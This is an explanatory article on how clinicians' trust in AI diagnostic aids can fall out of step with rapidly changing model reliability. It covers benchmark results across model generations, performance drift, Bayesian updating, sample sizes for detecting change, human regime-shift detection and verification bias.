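# How professional trust in AI advice adjusts when AI reliability changes quickly

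## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in an automated system matches how often that system is right. Psychologists and engineers first developed the idea for people such as pilots and plant operators, who often used the same equipment for years. Calibration is harder for professionals who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), because developers now replace their models every few months, and a replacement can be right more often, less often, or about different things. Clinicians are a good group to study because researchers have measured for decades how doctors and nurses adopt and abandon treatments and decision aids. A decision aid is any AI tool or older software that gives a professional a recommendation or a warning.

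Suppose an emergency physician's hospital installs an AI aid that reads the notes from triage, the quick first assessment on arrival, and proposes a diagnosis. In this invented example, the physician alone diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly, and the aid 70. After some weeks of poor suggestions she stops reading them, which is sensible. Then the vendor installs a new model that is right for 90 of every 100 patients, but the screen looks the same. If she keeps ignoring the aid, then in every 100 patients there are at least 10 whom it diagnoses correctly and she does not.

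The same update can instead lead her to trust the model too much. The vendor advertises the 90% figure, which it measured at another hospital, but the new model is right for only 72 of 100 of her own patients. She sees the advertised figure and a colleague is impressed, so she begins to accept the suggestions without checking them. As a result, she makes eight more wrong diagnoses per hundred patients than she would have made alone.

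Both mistakes happen when a professional's belief about an AI system no longer matches how reliable the system is. Do professionals update their beliefs as quickly as the systems change? When their beliefs are wrong, do they tend to distrust the system or accept too much of its advice?

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Reliability is how often an AI system's advice is correct on a given kind of case. Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how far they can depend on that advice, and reliance is whether they accept, check or reject it. Trust and reliance often differ. A doctor may think highly of an AI aid but ignore it because it takes four minutes to open, or doubt it but follow it because the hospital requires a written reason for every override. A survey of how doctors feel about an aid therefore cannot replace a log of what they did with it.

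Overreliance is accepting advice that should have been rejected or checked. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that was correct and would have helped. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these failures misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper on how people work with automation. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See made trust central to explaining them. They defined calibration as the match between how far a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Ferrario (2024) cites this definition in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, differing between functions that work well and those that work badly, and following changes in the machine over time. A physician whose trust correctly differs between functions can still fail to adjust it on the day of an update.

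Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and it is a common cause of overreliance. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. It can look like de-adoption, which is giving up a practice or tool after evidence shows that it is ineffective or harmful. The physician who stopped reading the old model's suggestions had good reason, because that model was worse than she was. If she had dropped the 90% model after two memorable mistakes, that would have been algorithm aversion.

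Ferrario, a philosopher, adds time to the definition. At any moment a system has an actual level of trustworthiness, which nobody knows exactly, and a level that its users perceive. Developers have only an estimate of the actual level, from testing before release. On Ferrario's account, a belief about an AI is justified only if it comes from a way of assessing AI that tends to produce beliefs that match the actual level, so being right by luck is not enough. If the vendor's 90% had happened to hold for the emergency physician's patients too, her trust would have matched the aid's reliability, but she would have based it on an advertisement, and trusting advertisements could mislead her after the next update. Ferrario also points out that users cannot test a system as developers do. Clinicians at the bedside cannot run thousands of test cases before deciding whether to accept one suggestion,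 so they rely on certificates from auditors and regulators, and on impressions.

Users also form impressions of an aid when it raises no alert. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesize that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, whatever they know about how often the system misses disease. Their thought experiment involves software that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A department can require its radiologists to record their own reading before they see what the software has flagged. This protects patients with flagged scans but does little for a patient whose nodule is among the missed 5%, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look, and the hospital later records the case as the radiologist's oversight. Karraz and Shahin have not measured how common this effect is. If they are right, it gets worse as correct alerts increase clinicians' trust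 in the aid.

### How fast medical performance has moved

The clearest evidence of change comes from giving successive models the same cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases as diagnostic puzzles, and developers of diagnostic software have tested their programs on such cases since the 1950s. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 70 of these cases that two of them had already given to GPT-4 for a 2023 study. The newer model's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one, or something very close, in 88.6% of cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4. The two models were released about a year and a half apart. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the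 same study, gives September 2024 as the release date of o1-preview.

Brodeur and colleagues then used the cases of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two experienced physicians, GPT-4o and o1 (the full version, which OpenAI released in December 2024) each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, when more information was available, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the physicians at 78.9% and 69.7%.

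In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the paper excellent but objected to a press release's mention of emergency room decisions. The model, o1, gave second opinions from written records and did not manage any patients. Newer models had replaced o1 before the paper appeared (see "How far published evidence trails current models").

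In a more recent study, also published in *Science*, on 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers tested MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinicians and decides step by step what to ask a patient and which tests to order. On more than 300 unusual cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports accuracy of 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians, and names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the best of the underlying models. The study did not include specialists, who would normally see such patients.

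Microsoft's June 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, reported 80% accuracy for the system with OpenAI's o3, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting, and 20% for generalist physicians. In sixteen months the system's score hardly changed, while the doctors' score nearly doubled. Doctors in the newer study could consult reference works, which probably explains much of the increase. Someone who remembered "four times as accurate" from 2025 and read "more than twice" in 2026 might conclude that the AI had got worse, when the bigger change was in the doctors' score.

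Answers to clinicians' everyday questions have improved faster. HealthBench Professional, a test from OpenAI, grades a model's replies to clinicians against checklists that physicians wrote. Successive ChatGPT models scored 32.9 (GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026), 38.4 (GPT-5.5 Instant, May) and 54.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol, August), according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test is deliberately hard and overrepresents the most difficult conversations by a factor of 3.5, so a score of 54 does not mean that 54% of ordinary answers are right. The scores still show clear improvement, and OpenAI saw improvement in live use as well. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers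 in which automatic monitors flagged a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

When AI reliability changes quickly, a good working habit can become outdated. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* recounts from the original HealthBench that in September 2024, doctors improved the answers of then-current models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians. A doctor who learned in 2024 that AI drafts needed correcting was right at the time, but seven months later that conclusion at least needed rechecking.

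### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A clinician cannot safely assume that a model's accuracy on one task will hold on another. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation across 86 tasks and 179,111 cases, accuracy fell from 0.74 on questions of medical knowledge to 0.20 on findings in three-dimensional scans, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also varied by specialty in *Hx2Dx* (2026), which tested seven models, several of them small, on 1,000 diagnostic conversations. Lung medicine was the hardest field, with an average accuracy of 26.9%. In dermatology, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout each solved one of 17 cases, while GLM 5.3 Flash stayed above 42% in every specialty. Seventeen cases is a small sample, but a dermatologist and an infectious disease physician could disagree about how reliable the same weak model is and both be right.

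The form of the question matters as much. On DiagnosisArena, a collection of hard cases, o1 chose the right diagnosis from a list 61.9% of the time but gave it without a list only 31.1% of the time. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) cites this gap as a warning about multiple-choice tests. Patients do not arrive with a list of options. The order of the options can also change a model's answer. In *CaseScope* (2026), a test of diagnosis from pathology images, four commercial models picked correctly from ten options in 57.3% to 78.3% of cases. When the testers rotated the options through all ten orders and counted a case only if the model was right every time, the range dropped to between 31.9% and 61.7%. A pathologist who tries a model once on a familiar slide and sees the right answer therefore has weaker evidence of its reliability than it may seem.

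Patient groups raise the same difficulty, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose an aid is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children, and that adults make up 80% of the test cases. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84.

The vendor's brochure lists the tool's overall accuracy of 84%, but at a children's clinic its accuracy is 60%. If an update raises accuracy to 95% for adults and lowers it to 50% for children, overall accuracy rises to 86%. The vendor can truthfully announce an improvement even though the tool is now less accurate for the children's clinic.

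Brodeur and colleagues found a milder case of this in real models. On the 70 journal cases where o1-preview beat GPT-4 so clearly, the two did equally well on 48, the newer model did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. A physician who had learned from experience where GPT-4 was dependable would have had to unlearn some of it, after a change that looked like pure gain in the summary. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the task:

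| Test | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or very close diagnosis, 70 journal cases | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| Perfect marks for written reasoning, 80 responses | 47 | 78 |
| Decisions on managing patients, 5 cases, median score | 42% | 89% |
| Diagnosis, 6 cases never made public, median score | 92% | 97% (no significant difference) |

The score on management more than doubled. GPT-4's score on the six unpublished cases had left little room for improvement, and a test with so few cases could not have detected a modest gain. In an interview for DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), Brodeur similarly complained that many models score so close to the maximum on current benchmarks that the tests no longer register improvement.

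The table omits the result that matters most for safety. Brodeur and colleagues also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider at first contact even when they are unlikely. The typical o1-preview list included 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the lists from GPT-4 or the physicians. Each group had 18 or fewer responses, too few to rule out a real difference. Still, a doctor who heard that the new model was much better at diagnosis, and so became less careful about dangerous conditions, would have had no support from the study. The word "superhuman" appeared in the preprint's title but not in the published version.

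### Updates and drift

The reliability of an AI aid can change through a model update or through performance drift. In a model update, a new version of the system replaces the old one. This happens on a specific date, the developer knows about it, and it can immediately change both the system's accuracy and the kinds of error it makes. In performance drift, the model stays the same but the conditions in which it is used change. Ferrario's examples include new drugs coming into clinical practice. In the arithmetic above, if a hospital opens a children's wing and children become half of its patients, the original aid falls from 84% to 75%. Drift can also happen suddenly. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm that had begun to raise spurious alerts after the Covid-19 pandemic changed its mix of patients.

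Drift has no release date or announcement, so people notice it only if someone is counting errors. Updates should be easier to spot, but product names often hide them. MAI-DxO keeps its name whichever language model it runs on, even though IT之家 reported that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models. The software around a model also affects performance. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

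Sometimes two versions of a model share a name at the same time. When OpenAI put the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, the July version stayed in use in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. The August version scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional. A month later, the launch table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed "GPT-5.6 Sol" at 60.5, which was the score of the version in Codex and ChatGPT Work at whichever effort setting scored highest. The August version also did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with live users. A doctor who moves from ChatGPT Work to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation can therefore switch to a model with different strengths and weaknesses without seeing the name change.

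## How quickly an observer could learn that an AI has changed

Even someone who reasons perfectly about an AI's record needs time to notice that its reliability has changed. How long she needs depends on how many of its answers she can check, how often it is wrong and how large the change is. These factors can be used to calculate, with probability theory, the fastest that a professional's trust could follow a model update. The calculations assume that the observer learns the right answer for every case she counts, but clinicians often do not (see "What theory predicts when feedback is missing and beliefs are wrong").

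### Adding new cases to old ones

The Beta-Bernoulli rule is the standard way to update a belief about how often something succeeds. It treats what a person already believes as if it were a number of cases she had already seen. Her prior belief, p0, is the chance she gives the AI of being correct on the next case. Her prior strength, S, is the number of observed cases that this belief is worth. After n new cases, of which the AI gets c right,

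belief = (S × p0 + c) / (S + n).

The emergency physician's diagnostic aid rose overnight from 70% to 90% accuracy. Her prior belief is 0.70, and the new version gets 18 of its first 20 cases right. If S is 10, her belief becomes (7 + 18) / 30, or 0.83. If she has checked 200 cases from the old version and counts them all as evidence about the aid, S is 200 and her belief becomes only (140 + 18) / 220, or 0.72. On average, her belief gets halfway to the new accuracy when n equals S, which takes 10 cases in the first situation and 200 in the second.

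Two questions are enough to measure the strength of a person's prior, S. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people what they would believe about an AI after one more correct answer and after one more wrong answer. Under the rule, the two replies differ by 1 / (S + 1). Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 would reply 73% and 64%. With S = 200, both replies would round to 70%.

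Not everyone gives usable replies. For many of those who did not, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same experiment, set S to 10 and repeated the analysis with 5 and 20. The choice of S affects the physician's belief only moderately. After 20 cases, it would be 0.86 with S = 5 and 0.80 with S = 20. The participants' actual beliefs moved about half as far as the rule prescribes (see "Laboratory experiments on how people revise beliefs about AI accuracy").

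Few rules do better than the Beta-Bernoulli rule as long as the AI stays the same. The rule gives a case from last year as much weight as one from this morning, and every new case adds one to the prior strength, S. A physician who has kept careful records for a year will therefore recognise a new version more slowly than a colleague who started last week. If she knows the date of the update, she can correct for this by keeping 0.70 as her starting guess and cutting S to about 10. Often she does not know the date, because many updates leave the product name unchanged.

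### Giving recent cases more weight

An observer who does not know when the AI will change can let old cases fade. Under a constant learning rate, she moves her belief by the same fraction of the error after every case:

new belief = t + a(x − t).

Here t is her current belief, x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the learning rate. If t is 0.70 and a is 0.05, a correct answer raises her belief to 0.715 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.665. The latest case has a weight of a, the one before it has a weight of a(1 − a), and each earlier case's weight shrinks by the same factor of 1 − a, so cases from an old version gradually stop affecting her belief.

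After k cases, the gap between her belief and the AI's true accuracy has shrunk, on average, to (1 − a)^k of its original size. Her belief never settles, because each new answer pushes it up or down. If the AI's accuracy is p, the standard deviation of these fluctuations is √[a × p(1 − p) / (2 − a)].

| Learning rate | Cases to close half the gap | Fluctuation at 90% accuracy (one standard deviation) | Belief after one wrong answer, starting from 0.90 |
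|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 14 | about 0.05 | 0.855 |
| 0.2 | about 3 | about 0.10 | 0.72 |

Learning faster therefore makes the physician's belief less stable. With a rate of 0.2, she learns about the better version within a few patients, but a single wrong answer then lowers her belief almost to its level for the old version. She needs four correct answers in a row to get back to 0.89, and an aid that is right 90% of the time is still wrong in one case out of ten. With a rate of 0.05, her belief is much steadier, but after 14 cases she has closed only half the gap. Halving the fluctuations in her belief means that she takes roughly four times as long to learn about a change.

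No fixed learning rate works well both before and after a change. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of an invented stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A learner with a fixed rate predicts the price well until the jump and badly just after it. A better learner uses a low rate most of the time and raises it when something surprising happens. In *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, the rate on each trial is Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, where Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred and τ reflects how unsure the learner already was. If τ is 0.05 and Ω rises from 0 to 0.5, the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.525.

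An observer can detect a change from a single price if a stock normally stays within a dollar or two of its average, because a jump of ten dollars is unmistakable. An AI's answer is only right or wrong, and one mistake is ordinary for an aid with 90% accuracy. The observer therefore has to see several mistakes before she has reason to suspect that the AI has changed.

One solution is to keep two running estimates, one slow and one fast, and to use the fast one only when they differ by more than some threshold. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues tested this "two-kernel" rule, among other models of how people learn, in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024). Suppose the slow and fast estimates have learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.3, close to the average they fitted in most of their experimental conditions. Starting from a belief of 0.90, three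 wrong answers in a row lower the slow estimate to 0.77 and the fast one to 0.46. These differ by 0.31, so the observer switches to the fast estimate.

With these settings, the observer would notice a collapse within three cases but would learn of an improvement only at the slow rate. If both estimates start at 0.70, even an unbroken run of correct answers never separates them by more than 0.15. With a lower threshold, the observer would notice the improvement sooner but would also have more false alarms. So an observer can be slow to give up justified distrust without disliking AI, because a correct answer from an AI she expects to be right 70% of the time surprises her less than an error from one she expects to be right 90% of the time.

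### How many checked cases it takes to detect a change

Hospitals and regulators usually want more than a running impression. They want to know whether the new version's error rate really differs from the old one's, and a standard sample-size calculation shows how many checked cases that takes. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions, p1 and p2:

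cases per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means the test will give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. The formula uses the normal approximation, which treats the difference between the two observed error rates as following a bell curve.

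Suppose an update cuts errors from 10% to 5%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 431 cases for each version. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* (Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch, 2007) uses the same percentages for second operations after ankle fractures and gets 433 patients per group from a slightly different formula. The table shows how long it takes to collect enough cases for a clinician who learns the right answer in 20 cases a week.

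| Change in error rate | Checked cases per version | Weeks per version | Errors expected in both samples together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | about 59 | 3 | about 24 |
| 10% to 5% | about 431 | 22 | about 65 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,313 | 116 | about 69 |

The emergency physician's aid improved so much that three weeks of checking would probably reveal it. Detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 5% would take 22 weeks, which is most of the six to nine months that a model family stays current (see "How far published evidence trails current models"). To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, the clinician would need more than two years with each version, and the vendor would have replaced both long before then. A decline in reliability takes as long to detect as an equal improvement, so a rise in errors from 1% to 2% would also go undetected for that long.

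Rare errors make it harder for a professional to track an AI from her own practice, because most of the information is in the errors. The last two rows of the table both describe a halving of the error rate, and both comparisons need between 65 and 70 errors in total. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time takes five times as long to produce that many errors as one that is wrong 10% of the time. Correct answers add little when errors are rare. If the physician is wondering whether her AI is still 70% accurate or has improved to 90%, three correct answers in a row are enough to double the odds in favour of the better version. If the choice is between 98% and 99%, she needs 69 correct answers in a row to double the odds, and a single mistake then cancels all of them.

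Other reasonable choices would change these figures. If the hospital already knows the old version's error rate exactly, it needs only about 238 cases from the new version to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, which still takes 12 weeks, and about 1,280 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes 64 weeks. Naqvi and colleagues note that the usual 80% power rests on treating a false alarm as four times as serious as a missed effect. For a clinical AI that may have become more dangerous, many people would consider a missed effect more serious. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of cases needed from 431 to about 578. The 5% false-alarm rate also applies only to a single test, so an observer who tests again every Friday will have more false alarms.

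A hospital can detect a change with many fewer cases if it tests both versions on the same ones, as Brodeur and colleagues did with GPT-4 and o1-preview. Only disagreements between the models count, so 70 cases were enough. The disagreements split 17 to 5, and a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 2% of the time if the models were equally good. But an individual clinician can rarely make this comparison, since the old version usually disappears when the new one arrives.

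Even planned studies often collect too little data. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of research on health professionals' education, where the median study had 25 participants and fewer than 1% of studies had 80% power to detect a small effect. A clinician who has watched an AI for a month and seen no difference since its update has learned very little about whether the AI has changed.

### How people judge whether something has changed

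The calculations so far describe an observer who handles evidence correctly. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people judge whether a change has happened. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw coloured balls. The computer always started with a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each of ten draws, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened.

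Across 18 rounds, Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the share of balls in each bin's main colour. That share was 60% when the bins were similar, and 75% or 90% when they were more distinct. Participants could see both figures on the screen throughout each round, so they had all the information they needed to work out the right answer.

Participants mostly reacted too little. After a blue ball, which is evidence of a switch, the typical estimate rose by about 8 percentage points, when it should have risen by about 16 under Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update. Participants also responded too weakly to differences in the figures on the screen. In the model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers, participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4%, and as if a 20% chance were 10%. A blue ball should have multiplied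 the odds of a switch by 1.5 when the bins were most alike and by 9 when they were most distinct, but participants behaved as if the figures were about 2 and 5.5.

People focus on the latest signals and pay too little attention to how reliable those signals are and how often change occurs, a tendency Massey and Wu call system neglect. As a result, people are most likely to underreact when changes are common and signals are clear, and most likely to overreact when changes are rare and signals are noisy.

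Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because someone who should answer 99% has almost no room to err upwards. To rule this out, Massey and Wu gave 32 students sequences for which the correct answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, though the bins and the chances of a switch differed widely. The pattern remained, and for 29 of the students, most of the comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

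In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, against 69% for a perfect observer, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. A perfect observer predicts blue as soon as a switch is more likely than not. Students first predicted blue too early when switches were rare and the bins similar, at an average true switch probability of 0.11, and too late when switches were common and the bins distinct, at 0.90.

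Those two averages somewhat exaggerate the mistake. In the condition with the clearest signals, one blue ball raises the probability from below 0.50 to at least 0.75, so even a perfect observer would have switched at about that level. An average of 0.90 still means that many students waited for a second blue ball. In the noisiest condition, some students may have occasionally guessed blue without believing that anything had changed, as people often do when they predict random sequences.

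*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) repeated the probability task with 30 people in a brain scanner and again found that they overreacted to noisy signals in stable conditions and underreacted to clear signals in unstable ones. Practice helps only a little. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, participants learned after every round whether and when the switch had occurred, but they stopped improving after roughly the first quarter of the session, with much of the neglect still in place.

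AI changes quickly in calendar time but slowly relative to the number of cases a professional sees. If updates arrive every six to nine months, a clinician who checks 20 cases a week sees 520 to 780 cases between them, so the chance that an update arrives just before any particular case is between 0.1% and 0.2%. That is far below the lowest chance of change in Massey and Wu's experiments. And when an update changes accuracy by only a few points, each answer is a very noisy signal of whether the AI has changed. These are the conditions in which people overreact and see change that has not happened, so on an ordinary day a clinician may decide after two or three bad answers that the aid has got worse.

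Just after a major update, a change is likely, and if the improvement is large, each answer is better evidence than usual. People react too little under these conditions. The same physician could therefore overreact to a random run of errors in March and underreact to a real improvement in April. Applying the results to clinicians is an extrapolation, because participants knew the exact chance of a switch and what each bin contained, and a clinician knows neither. Massey and Wu also suggest that people with a stake in the old state of affairs may be slower to accept a change, and their students had no such stake.

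### Pooling cases from many users

Most of the delay in the sample-size table comes from the fact that one person checks only 20 cases a week. If many users of the same AI combine their checked cases, they can detect the same changes in days. They do need more cases in total, because cases from one source resemble each other and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Naqvi and colleagues give the correction, which multiplies the required number by

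1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how alike cases from the same source are. With 20 cases from each clinician and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. To detect a fall in errors from 10% to 5%, the group needs about 840 cases per version, which 42 clinicians can check in one week. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, it needs about 4,510, which 226 clinicians can check in one week. One clinician alone would need 22 weeks for the first fall and 116 weeks for the second.

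Adding contributors is better than taking more cases from each. If each contributor is a hospital that supplies 100 cases, the multiplier at the same ICC is 5.95, and the smaller of the two comparisons needs about 2,560 cases instead of 840.

A shared database can also record which version produced each answer. Without that record, the database would mix answers from old and new versions, and its users would make the same mistake as the physician who counted 200 outdated cases, but with many more cases.

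Some of the infrastructure for detecting changes in AI performance already exists. The American College of Radiology has launched ASSESS-AI, a registry that collects data on how radiology AI performs in real use, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. But many hospitals have no such data to contribute. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024. Where hospitals do monitor AI, they often rely on informal comments from users, occasional audits and reports of harm, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes for radiology. A hospital cannot calculate an error rate from complaints alone, because they don't show how often the AI was right.

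*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes replacing such methods with formal statistical tests that compare two periods. Some would look for changes in the patients' data, and others for a decline in the AI's performance. The tests on patients' data take less work, since nobody has to establish the right answers, but they would miss a model update if the patients' data stayed the same.

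Even a perfect pool gives an average, which can mislead a particular clinic, as in the example of the children's clinic. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* therefore argues that every institution should test and monitor AI on its own patients. Running the same stored cases through each new version is not enough, so clinicians also have to review new cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that grade the output of clinical AI, argues that fixed test cases can reveal the return of known failures but cannot show whether the grader is still reliable for current patients.

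The Beta-Bernoulli rule can combine the two kinds of evidence. A clinician can take the pooled accuracy as her prior belief and choose the prior strength, S, according to how closely the other sites resemble her own. Suppose the new version's pooled accuracy is 90%, and she then sees it get 14 of her own 20 cases right. If the other sites treat quite different patients, she might set S at 10, and her belief would fall to 0.77. If their patients are nearly identical to hers, she might set S at 200, and her belief would fall only to 0.88. Large pools can also be broken down to give separate accuracy figures for children, for each specialty or for each type of scanner, which would give her a prior that suits her own patients better than an overall average.

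## What theory predicts when feedback is missing and beliefs are wrong

A doctor who orders a biopsy soon finds out whether the patient has cancer, but if she sends the patient home, she may not find out for years. Feedback that depends on a person's own decisions in this way is called selective. It can leave a doctor wrong about how reliable an AI is, however many cases she sees, because the cases she can check are not typical of the rest.

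### Learning only from the patients one treats

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) provides the best-developed model of this problem. A supervisor makes a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to biopsy a patient. Each time, she forms her own opinion, reads the machine's recommendation and acts if the chance of disease is high enough. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and it never changes. She uses Bayes' rule to update her belief, b, the probability that the machine is better. But she can update it only when she acts, because otherwise she doesn't see whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

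In an invented example, suppose 10 of every 100 patients have cancer, and a doctor biopsies anyone whose risk is at least 10%. Her own judgement is right for 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. A better machine would be right for 90% of each group and a worse one for 70%, and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to hers. She does best to follow the machine when b, her probability that it is the better one, is above 50%, and her own judgement when b is below 50%. Each recommendation she verifies as correct multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29, and each error she verifies divides them by 3.

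Suppose the machine is better than she is, and she follows it. In 100 patients, it flags nine of the 10 who have cancer and nine of the 90 who do not, so half of her 18 biopsies find no cancer. If b starts at 80% and the results alternate, starting with a cancer, b moves to 84%, 63%, 69% and then 42%. After the fourth biopsy, she stops following the machine, even though it is better. The machine also correctly clears 81 patients and misses one, but she does not biopsy them, so they have no effect on b. If she knew the outcome for all 100 patients, the odds in the machine's favour would rise more than 100,000-fold.

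Her evidence becomes less biased once she goes back to her own judgement. She now biopsies the 26 patients in every 100 who she suspects have cancer, and she can compare each result with the machine's recommendation for or against a biopsy. The machine is right for about 90% of them, so b climbs back above 50%. She starts to follow the machine again, and b falls again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends. While she relies on her own judgement, she misses two cancers per 100 patients instead of one and does 18 unnecessary biopsies instead of nine.

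How common the disease is decides whether she gets stuck. If a share p of patients have cancer, then following the better machine raises b on average only when

p × 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) > (1 − p) × 0.1 × ln(0.3 / 0.1).

This requires p to be above about 33%. For rarer diseases, false alarms make up too much of what she sees.

When the disease is common, a supervisor can make the opposite mistake. In a hypothetical referral clinic, 80 of every 100 patients need surgery, and a surgeon operates when the chance that a patient needs it is at least 80%. If she follows a worse machine that flags 56 patients who need surgery and six who do not, she sees that it was right in 56 of 62 operations, and b rises. The machine also wrongly clears 24 patients, but she never operates on them, so she does not discover those errors. If the first few cases go well, she can become permanently convinced that the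 machine is better. If they go badly, she returns to her own judgement, gets fairer evidence and may correctly reject the machine.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a supervisor who gives a machine's errors extra weight, as people with algorithm aversion do. If the doctor in the biopsy example counts each error as 2.2 errors, she stops hesitating and becomes certain that the better machine is worse. The same bias would keep the surgeon from trusting the worse machine. Without this bias, the doctor hesitates forever. A colleague may mistake her hesitation for algorithm aversion, an inference de Véricourt warns against in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*.

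These failures occur because the supervisor ignores the cases she has not verified, even though they contain information. In the biopsy example, a better machine flags 18 patients in 100 and a worse one flags 34, so she could tell them apart by counting flags. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she always learns the truth if she gives unverified cases their proper weight, and in the example about 43% of that weight would be enough. But she would need to know how common the disease is among her patients and how often each type of machine raises a flag, and few clinicians would know the flag rates just after a model update.

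The model is too optimistic because its supervisor reads every recommendation, even when she distrusts the machine. The emergency physician who stopped reading her aid's suggestions gets no evidence about its accuracy, so she will go on believing that it is right 70% of the time, however many times it is updated.

### Delayed diagnoses and second readers

In medicine, some of the missing feedback arrives late. A patient whose cancer the machine missed will probably come back with symptoms, but a patient it correctly cleared has no reason to return. Delayed diagnoses therefore correct unjustified trust but deepen unjustified distrust. In the referral clinic, the 24 patients who needed surgery come back ill, and the surgeon learns that her trust was misplaced. In the biopsy example, the one missed cancer is eventually discovered and divides the odds in the better machine's favour by three again,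 while the 81 correct all-clears still have no effect on the odds.

Feedback may also arrive too late to be useful. If a missed cancer takes 18 months to appear and the vendor updates the model every six to nine months, the doctor learns about a version that is two or three updates old.

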